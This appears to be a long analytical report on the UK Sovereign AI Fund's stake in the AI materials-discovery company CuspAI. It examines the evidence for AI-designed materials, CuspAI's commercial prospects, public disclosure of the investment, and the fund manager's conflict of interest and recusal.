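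Jin, Garcia and Smit (2025), in *Correspondence on "The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery"*, tried to reproduce the list of 135 promising MOFs and concluded that their apparent promise was an artifact of the method. Binding energy is the difference between the energy of the MOF with the gas inside and the combined energy of the empty MOF and the gas apart. Adding a gas molecule can shift the MOF into a more stable shape. If researchers then use the original, less stable shape for the empty MOF, the difference includes the energy released by the change of shape, and the binding looks too strong.

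To correct for this, Jin and colleagues removed the gas, let the empty framework settle again and used the lowest energy they found. They also threw out structures with errors such as missing hydrogen atoms, which affected about 40% of the structures in the underlying data. Only one MOF then met the criteria, and it was not among the original 135. They had limited computing power and left out some large or magnetic structures, so they may have missed a few MOFs that meet the criteria.

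CuspAI joined for the second dataset, which has nearly 60 million DFT calculations on about 15,000 MOFs and covers nitrogen and oxygen as well as carbon dioxide and water. Sriram and colleagues adopted the same kind of correction, which typically weakened the binding by more than 0.1 electronvolts, or about 10 kilojoules per mole. A shift of 0.1 electronvolts is a fifth of the threshold for a promising material, which helps explain how the earlier list went wrong.

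For this dataset, CuspAI generated 53,000 MOFs. The researchers rejected structures that collapsed or blew apart in a simulation, had overlapping atoms, were too large, or had pores of the wrong size. About 4,000 (7.5%) remained, and the researchers used 460 of them, chosen for variety rather than for how well they might capture carbon dioxide. CuspAI's generator may well be better now, but the 2025 paper doesn't show that it can design a good carbon-capture material. The paper also describes no attempt to make any of the 460.

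In the paper, the most accurate model for fast simulations had an average error of 0.077 electronvolts compared with DFT. How strongly a material holds a gas depends exponentially on the binding energy, so at room temperature an error of that size changes the predicted strength by a factor of *e*<sup>0.077/0.0257</sup>, or about 20.

Results were much better for well-known MOFs that laboratories have measured many times. The best model's error for carbon dioxide was 0.0145 electronvolts, a factor of about 1.8, and laboratories measuring the same MOF disagreed with one another by about as much. But for frameworks that change shape, one of the two main models did worse than guessing the average binding energy every time. The other did reasonably well, but neither was good at predicting which frameworks would change shape. These models are probably good enough to rule out bad candidates, but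 a company would be unwise to build a factory based on their predictions.

### PFAS, cars and chips

CuspAI's most advanced announced project is with Kemira. In May 2026, after six months' work, Kemira reported more than 5,000 new MOF designs and about 20 priority candidates from some 300 trillion possible structures. Evaluating them all in six months would mean checking 19 million a second, so the 300 trillion is almost certainly the number of possible combinations rather than the number CuspAI simulated. Narrowing 5,000 designs to about 20 is the more meaningful achievement.

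CuspAI calls the 20 candidates "validated" in its launch release for the AI Materials Foundry, and so do Tretikov and colleagues at NEA. Both then say that the candidates are going forward for testing and validation. Kemira doesn't call them validated and has published no laboratory results. "Validated" most likely means that the candidates passed CuspAI's computer checks. John Doerr, a CuspAI investor, told Tech.eu that the platform was "already solving hard problems" such as stripping PFAS from drinking water, a claim that seems premature.

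When the partnership began, the two companies said AI could cut materials discovery from as much as a decade to as little as six months, according to Business Weekly's *CuspAI and Kemira join forces in AI-driven materials innovation*. They met the six-month deadline only for the work done on a computer, and the slower work is still ahead. The new MOFs will have to beat granular activated carbon, the leading treatment today, on both cost and performance. Some US limits for PFAS in drinking water are in parts per trillion, a thousand times smaller than a part per billion, so a filter that works only just below one part per billion could still fail to meet them.

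Even so, this is a serious project. Kemira, which sells water treatment and knows what its customers need, is paying for further development. Kemira also says the work uncovered new chemical groups that could be useful in other filters, so the project could lead to a product even if none of the 20 MOFs does.

There is much less evidence from CuspAI's other projects. Its November 2025 agreement with Hyundai set up a framework for exploring materials for future vehicles. eWeek's *CuspAI Raises $450M as AI Materials Discovery Enters Its Validation Phase* (2026) notes that the agreement identified no finished material and gave no performance results. CuspAI has also published no results from its work for ASML or its search for substitutes for scarce chip metals.

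Tretikov and colleagues mention progress with customers on "synthesised and characterized materials", which suggests that somebody has made at least a few of CuspAI's designs. They don't say which materials, how many attempts failed or how the successful materials performed. Chipmakers have good commercial reasons to keep such results secret, and the investors who led the round may have seen them, so the public evidence could understate what CuspAI has done.

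### GNoME and the A-Lab

Researchers in this field have overclaimed before. In November 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced that GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones. GNoME learned from existing DFT results to predict whether a crystal would be stable. DeepMind checked the best predictions with DFT and used the results to train GNoME further.

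The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found that more than 18,000 of the compounds contained extremely scarce radioactive elements, according to a 2025 news feature in Nature. They also objected to calling the compounds "materials", because they think a compound becomes a material only "when it exhibits some functionality", as quoted by The Stack.

Disorder was a deeper problem. DFT usually predicts crystals in which every atom has a fixed place, but in real crystals similar elements often swap places, which can change the properties. Johannes Margraf, a computational chemist, and colleagues estimated that 80% to 84% of GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals would be disordered in reality. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who co-led the project, accepts that many will be, and says GNoME points to compounds worth investigating.

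DeepMind told Nature that GNoME's predictions had helped chemists to make several previously unknown caesium compounds. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a sceptical essay on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in claiming that no new material seems to have come from GNoME. DeepMind also pointed out that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds. This is good evidence that the predictions were often right, but those researchers didn't need GNoME to make them.

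The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, was meant to close the gap between prediction and experiment. Its team reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others re-examined the results and concluded that none was new. They argued that the robots had made known, disordered versions of the target compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab, replied that a reanalysis supported the results and that researchers normally count a disordered version as a success.

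The two sides still disagree, partly about what "new" means. A manufacturer would care more about whether the material works, which the A-Lab experiment was not designed to show.

### Laboratory results from 2025 and 2026

MatterGen, a Microsoft system developed by a team led from Cambridge, came closer to what CuspAI sells, because a user can ask it for a crystal with a particular property. For its laboratory test, Microsoft asked for a crystal that was very hard to compress, with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals. Collaborators in China made one of the proposed crystals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169 gigapascals. That is about 15% below the target, which is a good result for a first attempt. However, *Mofasa* (2025), a paper on a newer MOF generator, cites a critique arguing that MatterGen had reproduced a compound from its training data. The test is therefore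 decent evidence that MatterGen can target a property, but poor evidence that it can invent a material.

Prein and colleagues, at the French company Altrove and the Technical University of Munich, focused on whether chemists could make the predicted materials. They developed a score for this based on a compound's ingredients and structure, and used it to find several hundred promising structures that nobody had made in three large databases, including GNoME's. They chose 16, predicted recipes for them and made seven. The experiments took only three days, which is the most encouraging recent result for speed. But they had picked candidates that looked easy to make, and a company that needs a particular property often can't do that.

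Other projects have had lower yields. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, says that most AI-generated crystals either would never form or have no useful properties. It describes a team that narrowed an AI's predictions to six candidates and reported one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. In 2025 a group led from Singapore found two new crystals in the same family of compounds.

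The largest recent search was for superconductors. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a Chinese team's AI agent, ElementsClaw, screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 GPU hours and picked out 68,000 candidates. The team made four of them and confirmed that they superconduct. The AI had designed only one of the four from scratch. It found the other three by searching a database, correcting a database error, and adapting a similar structure.

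All four superconduct only at 6.5 kelvin (about −267°C) or below. Niobium-titanium, the alloy commonly used in hospital scanners, superconducts up to about 9 kelvin, so none of the four is an obvious replacement. Finding new superconductors is still a real scientific result, and the team has released its data for others to use.

General-purpose AI models can now do some of this work too. *Material Discovery Bench*, from Discovered Materials, tests whether they can find electrical insulators that conduct heat well. Chipmakers need such materials to stack memory and processors without overheating. Each of the seven models tested found new candidates that passed the computer checks, averaging between 1.3 and 4 per run. Only one candidate, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible synthesis route. Discovered Materials is trying to make the candidates in its laboratory.

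| Project | Computer results | Tried in the laboratory | Made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prein and colleagues | Several hundred likely to be makeable | 16 | 7 |
| Team described by Helix | Six finalists | Up to 6 | 1 |
| ElementsClaw | 68,000 candidates | Not reported | 4 |
| Material Discovery Bench | 1.3 to 4 candidates per run | Under way | None reported |
| CuspAI and Kemira | More than 5,000 designs, about 20 priorities | Not reported | None reported |

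These results weaken the position of any company whose main product is a list of candidate materials, because others can now produce such lists cheaply. CuspAI's value depends more on whether its candidates are unusually easy to make and likely to work. CuspAI could show this by publishing how many candidates it has tried and how many succeeded, but it has not done so.

### Rivals with their own laboratories

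Several of CuspAI's rivals are trying to solve the synthesis problem by running experiments themselves. Lila Sciences is building automated laboratories in which AI plans, carries out and analyses experiments. By December 2025 it was making thin films and sending them for testing. MIT's materials science department, to which one of Lila's founders belongs, quotes a magazine's view that such companies could cut discovery time from decades to a few years "if they succeed" (MIT DMSE, 2025).

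Cubuk left DeepMind to co-found Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in seed funding. Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery* reports that he used to be more cautious about AI for materials, because AI struggles to predict beyond its training data. It may therefore be better at improving known materials than at finding something like a room-temperature superconductor. Cubuk is now more optimistic, and the programme cites better language models and laboratory robots as reasons for a change of view. Google DeepMind is taking the same approach with its planned British laboratory.

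The case for owning a laboratory is that experiments produce the data the field lacks. *When High Capacity Becomes Undeployable* (2026) extracted 1,336 rows of carbon capture measurements from published papers, but only 146 of the usable results came from conditions like those of ordinary air. Only 27 of another 58 candidate results were usable, because laboratories had measured or reported things differently. A company that runs all its tests in the same way avoids much of this inconsistency.

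The two crystal databases to which CuspAI has exclusive training rights are valuable for learning which structures exist, but they contain little information about which recipes failed or whether a material lasts for a year in dirty water. CuspAI hopes to get that information from the laboratories in the Foundry. This is much cheaper than building its own laboratories and gives it access to a wider range of equipment, but the partner laboratories have other work to do and may not test materials in the same way.

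*CuspAI must own validation pipeline*, by the market-research company Sacra, argues that CuspAI needs more control over testing. It cites Orbital Materials, which designs materials and then pilots its own carbon-removal systems at data centres, including with Amazon's cloud business. Orbital therefore learns how a material performs in use and can eventually sell the finished system. Sacra's argument is partly speculative, but Orbital seems closer than CuspAI to testing a product in the field.

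### What would count as success by 2030

CuspAI had raised over $200 million before its Series B, according to the company profile in Kemira's release. The $450 million from that round brings the total to the "over $650M" listed on CuspAI's website, and investors will want far more than that back.

If the market valued CuspAI at ten times its yearly revenue in 2030, the company would need revenue of $260 million a year to be worth $2.6 billion, and $780 million to be worth three times that. If the $260 million came from a 3% royalty on products using its materials, customers would have to sell about $8.7 billion of those products a year. Even a 3% royalty on Kemira's entire 2025 revenue of €2.8 billion would come to only €84 million, so one good water filter would not bring in nearly enough.

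Fees for research and software look more achievable. The Foundry's 31 industrial partners would have to pay an average of about $8.4 million each a year to produce $260 million. Large chipmakers could easily afford that, but they probably wouldn't keep paying it for several years without getting something they could use.

The most useful early sign would be a laboratory outside CuspAI and Kemira making some of the 20 PFAS candidates and comparing them with activated carbon in real water, which could happen by 2027. A clear success by 2030 would be at least one CuspAI material on sale, with customers reordering it by the tonne, and a second in production trials in another industry. It would be better still if one of them were a chip material, since chipmakers can pay a lot for small quantities.

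It seems plausible that one material will be on sale by 2030, because Kemira has more than four years left and already knows the market. Royalties seem unlikely to support CuspAI's valuation by then, because scaling up takes so long. If CuspAI's earnings do justify a $2.6 billion valuation by 2030, they will more likely come from selling its software and research to large manufacturers.

CuspAI could earn good money from research contracts for years before any of its designs improved a battery, a chip or a water filter. That could satisfy investors without achieving what the Sovereign AI Fund hoped for when it bought shares in the company.

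## Whether the public can check the decision and its returns

Taxpayers can't yet tell what share of the gain would be theirs if CuspAI becomes very valuable. Sovereign AI's announcement left out the sum invested, the size of the stake and the terms. Company filings will probably show the sum and the stake by spring 2027. It is much harder to check how the fund decided to invest. This has mattered more since December, when a news site reported that the fund's managing partner has a financial interest in CuspAI.

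### The case for secrecy

The fund does not disclose individual sums because it considers them commercially sensitive. The UK government says most venture funds do the same. This secrecy has some justification, because a founder who knew that CuspAI had received £10 million might hold out for the same amount. The case for keeping special terms secret is stronger, because the fund will have to negotiate similar terms with other companies.

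Private venture funds keep their figures from the public, but they normally give their investors regular reports on what each holding cost and what it is now worth. The Sovereign AI Fund invests taxpayers' money, so taxpayers are in the position of those investors. CuspAI's $2.6 billion valuation is also public, so the price of its shares is not much of a secret.

### What other public investors publish

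The best comparison is Ineffable Intelligence, because two public investors joined its $1.1 billion seed round. The British Business Bank announced that it had invested $20 million, just under 2% of the round, but described the Sovereign AI Fund's contribution only as "additional capital". The company and its private backers, including Sequoia and Google, evidently accepted the publication of the bank's figure, and it is hard to see why publishing the fund's would have done more harm.

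The British Business Bank is less open about some of its other investments. For the pandemic-era Future Fund, it names the companies in which it still holds shares and updates the list every quarter, but it publishes amounts only for whole categories, such as insolvencies.

Totals still let the public check official claims. Bacudo (2026) reported in *British Business Bank boosts late-stage UK scale-up funding* that the bank's direct investments had risen from £290 million in October 2025 to more than £600 million in June 2026, across more than 50 companies. By those figures, the bank invested only about half of the money after October. The government had told a Commons committee that the bank invested the full £600 million after that date, so either one account is wrong or they cover different things. A total for the Sovereign AI Fund's nine investments would allow a similar check without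 revealing any company's terms.

A public investor can also explain its methods. The Scottish National Investment Bank's *Annual Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) includes reports from its Valuations Committee and its Risk Management and Conflicts Committee. The Sovereign AI Fund could publish similar reports without disclosing its contracts.

Other public bodies have withheld much more, with the regulator's support. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a public body for information, but the body can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests and the public interest doesn't outweigh the harm. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) decides complaints about refusals. In *National Wealth Fund* (2026), the ICO let the fund withhold everything a complainant had requested about its partnership with Amber Fund Management. A month earlier, the ICO (2025) had let the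 technology department, DSIT, withhold some information about ministers' meetings with Amazon on an £8 billion investment.

A request for the CuspAI sum alone would be narrower than either of these, and the requester could point to the British Business Bank's openness about Ineffable, but the request could still easily fail. Requests about the fund do sometimes produce results, such as Tom Darling's finding about US-owned companies.

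### Where the stake could appear

Companies House filings are more likely to help. A company must file a return of new shares, form SH01, within a month of issuing them. The return gives the price but doesn't name the buyers, who are listed in the yearly confirmation statement, form CS01. Tessl, another AI company, is a typical example. It issued shares on 28 January 2026, filed the return on 25 February and filed a confirmation statement on 9 March, according to Companies House's *TESSL AI LIMITED*.

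If CuspAI's UK company issued the July shares, the return reporting them should already be on the register. Companies House's *CUSP AI LIMITED* gives a confirmation statement date of 8 March and a deadline of 22 March, so the first list of shareholders after the round is due by 22 March 2027, unless CuspAI has changed the date or files early.

Anyone could use the two forms together to work out what the fund paid. As an invented example, suppose CuspAI had 10 million shares after the round and sold the new ones at $260 each, and the list showed 52,000 of them in the name of British Technology Investments (BTI), the company that buys shares for the fund. The government would own 0.52% of CuspAI and would have paid $13.5 million, or about £9.9 million. The real calculation would be as simple, provided that BTI holds the shares in its own name.

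If anyone can work out the sum invested within eight months of the deal, commercial sensitivity justifies at most a short delay in publishing it. CuspAI's filed articles of association should show any rights that belong to a class of shares, but investors usually put promises about jobs or research in a private agreement, which the filings will not include.

BTI's own accounts will probably add little information. Companies House lists its financial year as ending on 31 March and its filing deadline as 31 December, so the accounts covering July 2026 are due by the end of 2027. The company-data site Endole shows that BTI has previously filed "accounts for a small company", which require much less detail. A company generally counts as small if it meets two of three limits, on turnover, assets and staff. BTI has no staff of its own and apparently little turnover, so it could own shares worth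 hundreds of millions of pounds and still qualify.

Government accounts are even less detailed. DSIT's last annual report (2026), published six days before the CuspAI announcement, gives BTI one line in a table of public bodies. That line shows a net gain of £24 million for the year to March 2026 (listed as negative net expenditure). Most of this presumably came from BTI's older national security investments, because the Sovereign AI Fund did not launch until April. BTI now invests for both programmes, so a single total could hide a loss on one behind a gain on the other.

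The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, has a legal right to see documents that the public can't. It could read the committee's papers on CuspAI and, without publishing the contract, report on whether the fund followed its own rules.

### The managing partner's interest in CuspAI

In May 2026 the government appointed Suzanne Ashman as the fund's managing partner. She had been a general partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude, two venture funds run by Phoenix Court, which first invested in CuspAI in 2024 and invested again in the July round. Kanishka Narayan told MPs, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the managing partner chairs the Investment Committee, which approves most of the fund's deals.

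On 4 December, Williamson (2026) reported in *Revealed*, an article for the news site The Nerve, that Ashman holds carried interest in 17 investment vehicles set up by LocalGlobe and Latitude. Williamson compared these with CuspAI's and OLIX's filings at Companies House and found that three relate to investments in those two companies. The information about Ashman's interests came from documents that the business department mistakenly attached to its refusal of a freedom-of-information request. The department later asked The Nerve to delete the documents.

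Carried interest is a share of a venture fund's profits paid to its current or former managers. Suppose a fund raises £100 million and sells its holdings for £200 million. The investors get their £100 million back first. The managers then typically receive 20% of the £100 million profit, which is £20 million, and a partner entitled to a tenth of that gets £2 million. If the fund's shares in a company like CuspAI sold for £30 million more, this partner would get another £600,000. If the fund lost money overall, the partner would get nothing, however well that one company did. These figures are invented and do not describe Ashman's arrangements.

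Carried interest usually pays out only when a fund sells its shares, which can take ten years or more, so it can easily outlast the holder's time in a public job. Partners who leave a venture firm often keep some of it. Keeping it isn't improper in itself, and an October report by the campaign group The Citizens did not imply any wrongdoing.

The July investment probably made very little difference to the value of this interest, because the Sovereign AI Fund probably supplied only a few per cent of the round and private investors had apparently already settled the price. The fund's later decisions could matter more, such as whether to rescue CuspAI in a bad year or what to tell a department that asks its opinion before giving the company a contract.

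### The government's account

Ashman's job is a Civil Service appointment, and the government says ministers had no part in it. Narayan described a three-month competition with five stages and more than 60 candidates, and a further written parliamentary answer on 5 June repeated this account. According to Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), the interviewers included outside experts as well as civil servants. An open competition is a good answer to doubts about how Ashman got the job, but it doesn't resolve doubts about the carried interest.

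The government relies on recusal to manage conflicts of interest. Narayan told MPs that the managing partner takes no part in decisions that may involve "any real or perceived conflicts" with personal or financial interests. DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior official, agreed the arrangements.

A rule this broad should have kept Ashman out of the CuspAI decision, but no public evidence shows whether it did. The fund's declaration has two sentences about interests and names no companies, and its CuspAI announcement does not mention recusal. The government does not appear to have made any further statement in the first two days after The Nerve's article.

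The documents The Nerve received don't settle the matter. Ashman's conflict-of-interest statement, as Williamson describes it, is dated 10 November, nearly four months after the CuspAI announcement. Ashman may well have made an earlier one, since the government said in May that officials had already discussed the conflicts in detail. It is also unclear when the committee voted on CuspAI, or whether Ashman had started work by then.

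Better evidence should exist inside government. The Investment Committee reports to BTI's board every month, so its minutes or one of its summer reports should record who chaired the discussion of CuspAI. The government could confirm who chaired it without revealing commercial information.

It is less clear who enforces the arrangement now that DSIT is gone. The Cabinet Office leads the fund's announcements, but the business department had Ashman's statement. One of the two permanent secretaries presumably took over responsibility for the recusal, and the government should be able to say which one.

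### Recusal, divestment and blind trusts

The government appointed Ashman partly for a decade of venture capital experience, including early support for companies such as Tessian and Open Cosmos, which Sovereign AI (2026) cites in its appointment notice. Josh Lerner gives two main reasons why public venture programmes fail, and here reducing one risk increases the other. Officials who have never invested may choose badly, but experienced investors bring old holdings and friendships with them. James Wise, the fund's chair, is still a partner at the venture firm Balderton, according to EMEA Finance, although the chair has no stated role in approving individual deals. Hiring only people without such ties would exclude most experienced candidates.

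Recusal lets the fund hire these people without making them sell anything, but the fund loses their judgement when they have a conflict of interest. CuspAI and OLIX are two of the six investments the fund has announced since the end of May, so it should have had to decide a third of its recent deals without its managing partner.

Recusal also works badly if the decision passes to staff who report to the person stepping aside, because they know what their manager stands to gain. Someone from outside the team, perhaps a member of BTI's board, should chair the committee, and Ashman should not receive the papers. The recusal should cover computing time, contracts and later investments as well as the first purchase. It should also cover personal ties, since Ashman's statement mentions "professional relationships" with former colleagues and founders.

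The most useful addition would be a public list of the companies from which Ashman is recused. The list could leave out the value of each interest. Phoenix Court already names CuspAI and OLIX on its website, so listing them would reduce Ashman's privacy very little.

Divestment, or giving up the interest altogether, would remove the financial conflict. Listed shares are easy to sell, but carried interest has no ready market, and holders usually can't transfer it without the venture firm's consent. The most likely buyer might be the former employer, Phoenix Court, and a private deal with it would raise further questions. A credible sale would need an independent valuation and would have to happen before the new manager took any relevant decisions. A less drastic option would be to give away any future profit from companies that the public fund backs. Either option could cost a candidate a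 lot of money and deter good people from taking the job.

A blind trust is the least suitable of the three. The owner hands assets to a trustee, who manages them without telling the owner what the trust holds. This can work for listed shares, because the trustee can sell them and buy others. But Ashman already knows that the LocalGlobe and Latitude funds own part of CuspAI, and a trustee could not easily replace the carried interest. The trust would be credible only if the trustee sold the interest, which would amount to divestment.

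For a fund like this one, recusal with a public list of companies is probably the best compromise. The government has already promised the recusal, so it would only have to publish the list.

### How the government will judge the fund

In the answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan told Parliament how the government would judge the fund but gave no targets or dates. Outsiders can still follow some of what the government plans to assess for CuspAI.

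| What the government will assess | What outsiders can see | What they can't easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Later funding rounds; total staff in CuspAI's accounts | Progress on confidential projects |
| Anchoring in the UK | Headquarters and registered office | How much of the research and hiring happens in Britain |
| Private capital | The $450m round | How much of it depended on the fund |
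| The wider industry | New companies and partnerships around Cambridge | Whether the fund caused them |
| Return to the taxpayer | The price, if CuspAI lists or someone buys it | What the stake is worth in the meantime |

The easiest things to count are poor measures of what the fund achieved. DSIT's published indicators for economic growth included the number of new British "unicorns" (private companies valued at $1 billion or more) and the value of equity investment in research-intensive companies. CuspAI could count towards the first because its July round valued it at over $1 billion, and the $450 million it raised could count towards the second. Both would look like successes even if the company would have raised the same amount without the government.

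The government has planned more careful evaluations elsewhere. In its December 2025 letter to the Commons science committee, DSIT described a framework for evaluating one Act of Parliament, with detailed questions and sources of evidence for each of the Act's sections and duties. With a similar framework for the fund, the government could define in advance what counts as anchoring and choose unsupported companies for comparison.

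In its May strategy, Sovereign AI promised to be open about its areas of focus and to update them regularly, which is already easy to check. It started with five areas and added Physical and Industrial AI in October, so it seems to be keeping this promise. However, the list is meant to help founders decide when to apply, and it gives taxpayers no information about results.

To judge whether CuspAI is anchored in Britain, the public would need to know how many of its staff worked there when the fund invested and how many do each year afterwards. CuspAI's accounts must give its average number of employees, but they don't have to break it down by country. The fund could ask every company it backs for its British headcount and publish the figures each year. It would need to start soon, because without a figure for July 2026 the public won't be able to tell in 2030 how much CuspAI's British workforce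 has grown.
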